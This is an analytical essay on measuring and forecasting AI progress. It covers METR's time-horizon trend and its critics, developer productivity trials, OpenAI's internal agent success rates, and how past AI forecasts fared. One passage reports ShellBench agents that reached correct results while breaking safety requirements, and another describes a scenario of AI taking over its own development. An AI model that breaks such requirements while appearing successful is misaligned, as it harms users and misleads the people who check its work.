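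The objection is weaker against the growth rate. METR measured horizons in several other fields and found similar exponential trends at different levels. It expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the trend is the same everywhere, a field where horizons are a hundredth as long as in software would be two years behind at growth of 10 times a year, and almost four years behind at 3.3 times. But only some fields have tasks that people can time and score automatically, and work that is hard to measure this way might also be hard to improve through the training that produced the trend. Similar growth in the fields METR could measure is therefore weak evidence about the others.

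### Who the people were

Witkin also criticises the small human sample. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically had about four human attempts per task, and that for 29% of the 228 tasks it used an expert's estimate because it had too few valid timings. METR replies that its contractors are skilled, with an average of about five years of relevant experience. It thinks the recorded times are probably longer than an expert would need, because the contractors lack context.

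*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong in November, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for the failed attempts that METR leaves out. Counting the failures raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some people never finish is harder than its successful times suggest. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

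The doubling time hardly changes because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor shifts the whole line without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at a doubling time of 3.6 months it moves the date at which a model reaches a given horizon by about four months. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by assigning stronger people to the harder tasks, which the public data cannot rule out. Their faster times would make long tasks look shorter than they are, so true growth would be faster than the plot shows.

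Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem with the scale, which assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They instead estimated the relationship from 26 models' results. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted held-out results better than the standard one.

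Models crossed the flat stretch in the period between GPT-4, which had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and the reasoning models of late 2024. Some of the growth in those years therefore took little improvement in ability, and a trend fitted to that period could overestimate growth on longer tasks. The flat stretch does not explain the four doublings between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos, which all happened above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

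### Half right

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, objects to the 50% threshold because an assistant that fails half the time is little use for most work. METR also publishes the 80% horizon. METR says it doesn't go higher because measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones would distort the result. It expects the trend at higher reliability to be similar, because the 50% and 80% trends are similar to each other.

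That is a reasonable answer about the growth rate, but an employer can't use it to work out what a model can do today at 99% reliability. On the Mythos curve, the 99% horizon is about 4 minutes, nearly eight doublings below the 50% horizon. If the curve only shifted toward longer tasks as models improved, it would take about 28 months at the 3.6-month doubling rate for models to become 99% reliable on the tasks they now get right half the time. That estimate depends on the 99% end of the curve, which METR fitted mainly to describe the middle.

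### When models solve the longest tasks

MMLU saturated when the best models all scored near the top. METR's measure fails differently, because it estimates a model's horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, and this requires tasks the model cannot do. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the results give a lower bound on its horizon but barely limit how long it could be. Lee reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

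David Rein of METR wrote that the measurement was "extremely noisy", and his colleague Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. In March, METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. METR (2026) had acknowledged in its February progress report that the revised suite was already nearly saturated. It now warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite, so Mythos is at the edge of what METR could measure.

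The uncertainty range for this one model, 5 to 66 hours, spans 3.7 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. A trend line through many models is more certain than its last point, but the last few points matter most for judging whether progress has recently sped up.

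Longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for a month to do it.

Some forecasters get past the limit by converting benchmark results into hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes a rule of thumb that a five-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponds to a doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the most powerful models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. But the rule comes from models that METR had already measured, and nobody has checked that it holds for stronger ones.

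### The November update and tasks that need judgement

METR released a new suite in November. The update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), has a full title that ends "and are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than the old ones. Estimating times can extend the scale without the cost of hiring people for weeks, but errors in the estimates directly affect the horizons measured for the strongest models.

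METR also tested models' judgement on tasks without quick feedback. Models designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers scored, and rated philosophical arguments, which they did worse than people. METR had begun this kind of testing by September, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release (METR, 2026). The five tasks in that evaluation included assessing a set of conceptual arguments and a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The contest is scored by training time, but assessments of the arguments have to be compared with people's opinions.

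Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on evaluation-design tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings can both be true if the bar is lower than real usefulness, or if the harsher verdict covers all the models together. Quoting only the first would leave out a year of clear improvement, and quoting only the second might suggest that METR now uses AI-designed evaluations in its work.

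These exercises cannot extend the trend line, because two ratings a year apart show the direction of change but not how many months separate "borderline" from "good". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The exercises are still the most relevant evidence in the update for forecasting rapid generalisation, because choosing a research direction or designing a test resembles open-ended work much more than fixing a program does. They show that models are weaker on open-ended work than on verifiable tasks and that they are improving, but not whether the gap is narrowing.

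### Anthropic's faster year

Extrapolating a trend line means assuming that the causes of progress will continue as before. METR examined that assumption at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied internal data and interviewed about 15 people at the company to find out how much AI was speeding up AI research. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

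Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors) quotes the finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement was that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the present acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

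The figure of 1.9 is a ratio of two growth rates, so it depends on the earlier rate and on an index whose steps may not be equal. METR warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. If the normal rate was 20% higher than the one METR used, the ratio falls to 1.6. METR also says it may be overestimating the acceleration because the index focuses on verifiable tasks. On the other hand, some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index had sometimes understated practical gains.

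Outsiders have also proposed other causes. Naam notes that much of Anthropic's acceleration in public results came from catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Both findings can be true if the extra money was spent on things other than training runs, such as staff and experiments, but there is not enough public evidence to determine how much of the gain came from AI.

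The published version omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In return for access, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it said the redactions removed information that could help other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that its conclusions depended on redacted material, and acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also question METR's independence, because its access depends on Anthropic's cooperation. Unpublished models also affect how progress looks. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see a steady pace apart from one jump at Mythos.

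### Extrapolating a rate that changes

If the rate of progress can nearly double in a year, a forecast needs an assumption about how the rate itself will change. Suppose a horizon starts at 16 hours and the next doubling takes 3.6 months. Later doublings might each take 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more:

| Each doubling takes | Time to 128 hours (3 doublings) | Time to about 2,050 hours (7 doublings) |
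|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 9.8 months | 19 months |
| the same time | 10.8 months | 25 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 11.9 months | 34 months |

The three assumptions predict dates that differ by about two months after three more doublings and by 15 months after seven. Measurements made during the coming year would therefore barely distinguish them, especially with intervals as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, even though they predict very different dates for later doublings. The accelerating version cannot hold indefinitely, because it implies that an unlimited number of doublings would occur within 36 months.

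How to extrapolate Anthropic's acceleration depends on its cause. If AI caused most of it, better models could speed up research further, and the accelerating row is a serious possibility. If Anthropic was catching up or spending more, progress may later return to its old rate. METR saw no important bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it reports that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks.

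Extrapolating the acceleration produces the most dramatic forecasts. Mother Jones quotes a recent remark by Ajeya Cotra of METR that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". The word "naively" matters because the calculation assumes that the feedback will continue, that bottlenecks will not appear, and that gains on well-specified tasks will carry over to research that nobody can score automatically. METR found some evidence for the first two assumptions at one company, but results on its judgement tasks so far give little support to the third.

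Dividing the 3.6-month doubling time by 1.9 also risks counting the same acceleration twice, because that doubling time already reflects models released since October 2025, including some of Anthropic's. The result would be a doubling every 1.9 months, or growth of about 80 times a year, a rate that METR has not measured.

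## AI at work compared with test results

METR measures time horizons on tasks it chose because a program could score them. To forecast how a model will perform in a job, people also need to know how much worse models do on real work than on tests. Researchers have estimated this gap by timing people who work with and without AI, and by counting how often agents finish the tasks staff give them.

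### A trial on real software projects

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's randomised trial of AI tools from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

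Each developer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that job. The 246 jobs took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour. On jobs where AI was allowed, they could use any tool, and most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

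Some earlier studies counted lines of code or finished tasks. AI can raise those numbers without saving any time, because it writes longer code and people split their work into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues avoided this by defining the tasks before randomly assigning them and measuring how long they took.

| Forecast or result | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers, before starting | 24% less |
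| Developers, after finishing | 20% less |
| 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured | 19% more (interval 2% to 39% more) |

If a job took ten hours without AI, the machine-learning experts expected it to take about 6.2 hours with AI, but it took 11.9 hours on average. The experts had a detailed description of the study and could earn money for accurate forecasts.

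The developers were good at predicting which jobs would be long. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. But they misjudged AI's effect, and at the end they still believed it had saved them time. Since everyone gave a single number instead of a range, the trial shows that they expected too much from AI, but not whether they were overconfident.

The researchers recorded the developers' screens to find out why AI slowed them down. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. AI also slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The developers said that the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that contributors pick up over the years.

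Becker and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone as an agent on some of the same projects, could often write the core of a solution. But it typically left out documentation or important tests, or didn't follow the project's style rules. A benchmark that checks only whether the code works would pass many of these attempts.

The trial covered 16 people, one kind of work and models that newer ones have long since replaced. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from it and said that better models might soon speed up the same developers. Treating the 19% slowdown as a lasting fact about AI and programming repeats the experts' mistake of extrapolating carelessly.

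### Why the follow-up was hard to measure

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Pay had also dropped to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

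Suppose a developer has ten jobs that each take two hours without AI. AI cuts the time by 5% on seven of them and by 60% on the other three. The total falls from 20 hours to 15.7, a saving of 21.5%. If the developer leaves the three jobs where AI helps most out of a trial, the trial will measure a saving of only 5%.

Some developers also ran several agents at once, or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, so they could not say how long each task had taken. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an independent reanalysis, estimates an overall time saving of about 6% from the raw data. It then fills in deliberately high values for the missing developers and tasks, which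 raises the estimate to about 20%.

The two trials also show that users' impressions of how much AI helps them deserve little weight. Developers who now refuse to work without AI may well be right about its benefit, but the developers in the first trial were also sure of it, and they were wrong.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

Counting finished tasks doesn't require people to work without AI. In September 2026 OpenAI published success rates for tasks its researchers give to coding agents. It used an AI classifier to judge whether each agent had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed.

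OpenAI counted only tasks whose true result it could determine, and left out those the classifier marked as uncertain. It also dropped chart points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Leaving out uncertain tasks can greatly affect the success rate. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain, the published rate is 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

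According to the September report, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. The company's November figures are stricter and count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

By that standard, OpenAI estimates that success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success depended as much on the kind of work as on its length. The table combines OpenAI's summary with figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and from the Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).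 Some of the table's categories are broader than others and may overlap.

| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

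Code did not rank highest, though a forecaster might have expected it to because it is easier to check than a written summary. Part of the reason may be that faulty code breaks visibly, while a mistake in an analysis can go unnoticed and the work be counted as a success. TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain errors that take substantial effort to correct.

In September OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system able to carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later OpenAI's agents were completing about a third of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The two statements are compatible because "able to" does not specify a success rate. Without a specified rate, nobody could have scored a forecast that OpenAI would reach the goal.

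Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. A tool that fails half the time can be that useful if its failures are easy to spot and a researcher can run several attempts at once.

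### Naam's nine and sixteen minutes

In November 2026, Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* used these figures to argue that benchmark-based forecasts badly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google, which published similar data when it released its Gemini Argon model. Estimates that convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style hours are roughly nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure, and six hours, 41 times the Google one.

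The OpenAI figure is easy to check roughly. Take three hours and six hours as typical lengths for the two groups of tasks (more exactly 2.8 and 5.7, the midpoints on a doubling scale), and draw METR's kind of curve through the two success rates:

| Month | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

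This agrees with Naam's 16 minutes, but partly by luck, since he first raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. The 80% length is also far outside the data, so small changes in the success rates change it a lot. If the October rates were 48% and 33% instead of 46% and 35%, it would be 34 minutes, and if they were 44% and 37%, it would be under 4 minutes. The 50% length would stay close to two hours in both cases.

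Unclear requests shorten the 80% length proportionally more than the 50% length. Suppose 15% of workplace requests fail whatever the model does, because the researcher left out a necessary detail or asked for something impossible. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the model must then succeed on 94% of the rest. On the curve for Claude Mythos Preview, that shortens the 80% length from 3.1 hours to 36 minutes and the 50% length from 16 hours to about 10. If more than 20% of requests were bound to fail, no model could reach 80% at any length. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, and he reports that changing the size of the adjustment does not alter his overall conclusions. Someone who wants to know how useful AI is at work might prefer to leave the effect in, because unclear requests are part of most jobs.

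The human times are a larger problem. METR times skilled people who have never seen the project, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, 16 minutes of that person's time could equal more than two and a half hours of a newcomer's, and the gap would fall from a factor of 33 to about 3. If the estimates assume a generally skilled person, the correction does not apply. The tenfold difference could explain most of the gap, although Naam treats it as too small to explain the gap.

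Staff also choose which tasks to hand over, and their choices change. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise in success may come from staff learning to give agents the tasks that suit them, which would make the improvement look larger than it was. Changes in delegation could also hide an improvement. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of routine tasks and 20% of ambitious ones, and staff give it equal numbers of each, so it succeeds on 40% overall. A better agent succeeds on 75% and 30%. If staff trust it more and make four fifths of its tasks ambitious, its overall rate falls to 39%. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer work.

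The benchmark figure in Naam's comparison is also uncertain, because it depends on the unchecked conversion from index points to hours. METR measured 3.1 hours for Mythos at 80%, which is about 11 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, instead of the 33 times in Naam's comparison.

People who trust the trend line can answer objections about its level with Kwa and colleagues' 2025 argument that the trend would hold even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten, because fast exponential growth quickly makes up such differences. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's recent pace. Naam replies that growth at work is slower too. iXBT reports that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has been rising by 16.4 points a year, which means that, at the usual five points per doubling, the 80% length should have grown almost fourfold between March and October. On the rough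 curve above, it grew by about a quarter.

Zvi Mowshowitz draws the opposite lesson from the evidence inside companies, taking METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed as a sign that AI could largely take over its own development within about a year. Naam criticises Anthropic for publishing too little about how its agents do on everyday tasks. Both kinds of evidence can be right, since an agent that finishes half its tasks can still speed up a laboratory that runs thousands of them.

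### Tests built from paid work

Other researchers have tried to bring tests closer to paid work. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, gives AI agents projects that freelancers had already completed for clients, in fields such as architecture and video, and people judge whether the AI's version would be acceptable. When it appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. OpenAI's GDPval, released a month earlier, asks professionals in 44 occupations to compare a model's work with an expert's. At its release, they rated the best model's work as good as the expert's or better in just under half of cases.

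The same generation of models scored almost 50% on GDPval and about 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, two tests of professional work. GDPval gives the model a specified task and the files it needs, while the Remote Labor Index requires a whole project as a client would receive it.

Scores on both have risen sharply since. In July 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #175* that the Remote Labor Index "shoots upwards with Fable", Anthropic's model. One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots*, from the same month, describes GDPval results as rising faster than exponentially. Growth that fast cannot continue for long on a scale that stops at 100%. A steep rise from 2.5% can also still leave most projects unfinished.

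One Useful Thing also reports a result from Epoch AI, in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone for 14 hours and built a software package that would have taken people 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, even 2 weeks is five times the 16-hour horizon METR measured for Mythos, but one success isn't enough to estimate a success rate. The top of the range of human times is also more than eight times the bottom for this single project, so a factor of 33 between two sets of estimated human times looks less exact.

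ShellBench, a 2026 test, gives agents everyday personal tasks involving emails, calendars, outdated information and phishing attempts. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that the best-scoring model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half the tasks. About 10% of the attempts that generally produced the correct result broke at least one safety requirement, and a test that checked only the result would have passed them.

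Open-ended research remains the hardest case. The rejected papers that Kapoor and colleagues described came from "shadow evaluations". AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains the method. The researchers asked the people behind two unpublished papers to write down their main questions, then gave agents those questions, six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The answers could not be in the training data, and people who had spent months on the same problem judged the results.

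The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. Their automated reviews raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of one of their budgets unspent. The judges knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a tiny sample. But METR's tasks seldom expose errors like spending a budget badly or failing to change course. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work, which includes loose limits on resources and few tasks that punish mistakes.

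### How large the discount is

The size of the discount depends heavily on how people express it. OpenAI's October results can be set beside METR's curve for Mythos, the strongest model whose horizon the previous section worked through:

| Measure | Mythos on METR's tests | OpenAI's agents at work |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of about 3 hours | 81% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of about 6 hours | 71% | 35% |
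| Length at 50% success | 16 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Length at 80% success | 3.1 hours | 16 minutes |

AI agents succeed at work about half as often as they do on tests. The tasks they can complete at a 50% success rate are about 7 times shorter at work than on tests, and at an 80% success rate they are about 11 times shorter. These figures come from the same data. They differ because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a moderate drop in success corresponds to a large drop in task length. OpenAI's October agents were probably stronger than Mythos, which would make the true gap larger, but experts' speed on familiar code could make it much smaller. A forecaster who has only a test result for a well-specified software task should expect the success rate at work to be closer to half the test rate than to the full rate, and should adjust further for the kind of work.

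The discount does not appear to be shrinking. On the rough curve, the 50% length at OpenAI doubled about every five months between March and October, compared with 3.6 months on METR's tests, and the 80% length barely changed. Results at work also trail test results by more than a year. The 51 minutes for March 2026 are close to the one-hour horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released 13 months earlier. October's 2.2 hours fall between that horizon and the roughly three and a half hours that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had on METR's revised tests, so the delay in October was between 14 and 20 months.

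A constant delay would still mean fast progress at work, since success on both groups of tasks at least doubled in seven months. Because staff choose the tasks, it is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from better agents and how much from different requests. OpenAI could find out by giving each new model the same sample of requests from March.

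## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

Many forecasts about language models gave dates that have now passed. Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 mostly underestimated benchmark scores, company revenue and progress in mathematics, while company leaders' best-known forecasts mostly predicted changes to jobs too early.

### Surprises from 2020 to 2023

In mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest for superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. They forecast the best scores that models would achieve a year later on MMLU and on MATH, a set of high-school mathematics contest problems. Ajeya Cotra (2023), in *Language models surprised us*, reports that they expected 57% on MMLU, where the best model reached 68%. On MATH they expected 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%.

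The miss on MATH was due to a single paper, on a model called Minerva, that appeared one day before the deadline. Until then, the best published score was about 7%. If the contest had closed two days earlier, the superforecasters would have looked too optimistic. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than the superforecasters had. His 2022 forecasts of the July 2023 scores were much better. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both near the middle.

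The research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. The first survey asked 352 of them about 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their overall sense of how fast AI would progress "just right". But Cotra found that they had overestimated progress in games and robotics and underestimated it in language and programming. They expected AI to write simple Python algorithms around 2026, and it did so in 2021. Researchers surveyed in mid-2022 thought AI was still years away from writing a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT could do it within months.

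Forecasters in larger tournaments also underestimated progress on benchmarks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions that have come due from a tournament on existential risk. Participants underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and a reading test, and superforecasters underestimated it most. An Open Philanthropy analysis of a prize tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus also found that people underestimated benchmark progress.

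Cotra's own 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, shows how one bad input can distort a careful forecast. She estimated how much computing power AGI would need, how fast companies would get it, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount needed, and arrived at the 2050s. Nobody can check that date yet, but Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her inputs with later data. She was close on spending and the price of chips, but she assumed algorithmic gains of about 30% a year, and the measured figure is about 200%.

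Cotra assumed that efficiency would grow by 30% a year, but it grew by 200% a year. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243, so this input was wrong by a factor of about 65. She had relied mainly on a study of an old image-recognition task, where researchers had already made the easy improvements, and then assumed progress towards AGI would be slower still. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

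### What 421 people expected of 2025

At the end of 2024 many people were arguing about whether AI progress had hit a wall. The website AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded with a survey. Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, explain that it ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 usable responses. Epoch AI published the results:

| Question for the end of 2025 | Level when the survey ran | Median forecast | Result |
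|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard problems with checkable answers) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

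While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score from 55% to 72%. People who answered before the announcement were therefore forecasting from lower scores than those in the table.

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and other leading models might have scored higher. Some individual RE-Bench forecasts were impossible because they exceeded 1.82, the average of the maximum scores on the seven tasks.

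Some forecasters who underestimated Cybench scores had not extrapolated from past scores and had reasoned only that the test was hard. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. This second group misjudged companies' incentives, and a better understanding of language models would not have corrected that mistake.

Respondents forecast higher scores on SWE-bench than models achieved. They argued that the tasks suited reasoning models, that companies trained hard for this test, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they are off the bottom of the scale. Epoch AI thinks all of these arguments were right and finds the result slightly puzzling. 87% of the problems have been solved by at least one model it has run, but no single model has solved that many.

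The survey's starting figure for revenue was out of date because it relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the right starting point, but it grew by a factor of about 4.8.

These respondents were among the most optimistic people about the speed of AI progress. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Yet they still underestimated AI revenue by a factor of two. They overestimated how much AI would worry the public, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

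Respondents who expected machines that do everything to arrive by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected them later. Epoch AI points out that a person can expect fast progress on benchmarks but slow progress towards such machines, if they think the two are only weakly related. The 2025 scores could not settle the disagreement between the two groups, which is the one that matters for rapid generalisation.

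### The expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compares the panel's forecasts with what happened. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

Todd forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, making him more optimistic than most of the panel. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming-contest problems, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public. Models reached 53% a year earlier.

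The panel forecast time horizons later, when a faster trend was already visible. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year, from a starting level of 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

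The experts' median forecast matches the old trend. Over the 8.4 months from 20 April to the end of December, a time horizon of 1.5 hours grows to about 3.4 hours if it doubles every seven months, and to about 7.6 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November. The medians do not show how the experts reached their forecast, but the experts put little weight on the faster rate.

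Their longer-range forecasts implied slower progress than either trend. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. Even at one doubling every seven months, the horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to eight in about 17 months, by the autumn of 2027. The median expert was therefore forecasting a marked slowdown. There might be good reasons to expect one, but the measurements up to then showed no sign of it.

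The panel is even more cautious on broader questions. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, a 50% chance that this happens by 2050. Together, these imply about a 40% chance by 2050. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what company leaders have warned of.

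### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027 and becomes superintelligent. The scenario included many numbers that the group could later check. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that by the end of 2025, progress on the measurable parts of the scenario was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a development forecast to take 12 months would take about 18.5 months.

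The grade depends on how the graders combined the predictions. Averaging over categories gave between 58% and 66%. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, but seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

Individual measures varied much more than the average. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The authors later decided that they had overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025, so their estimate at the end of the year was roughly the same as the scenario's starting value.

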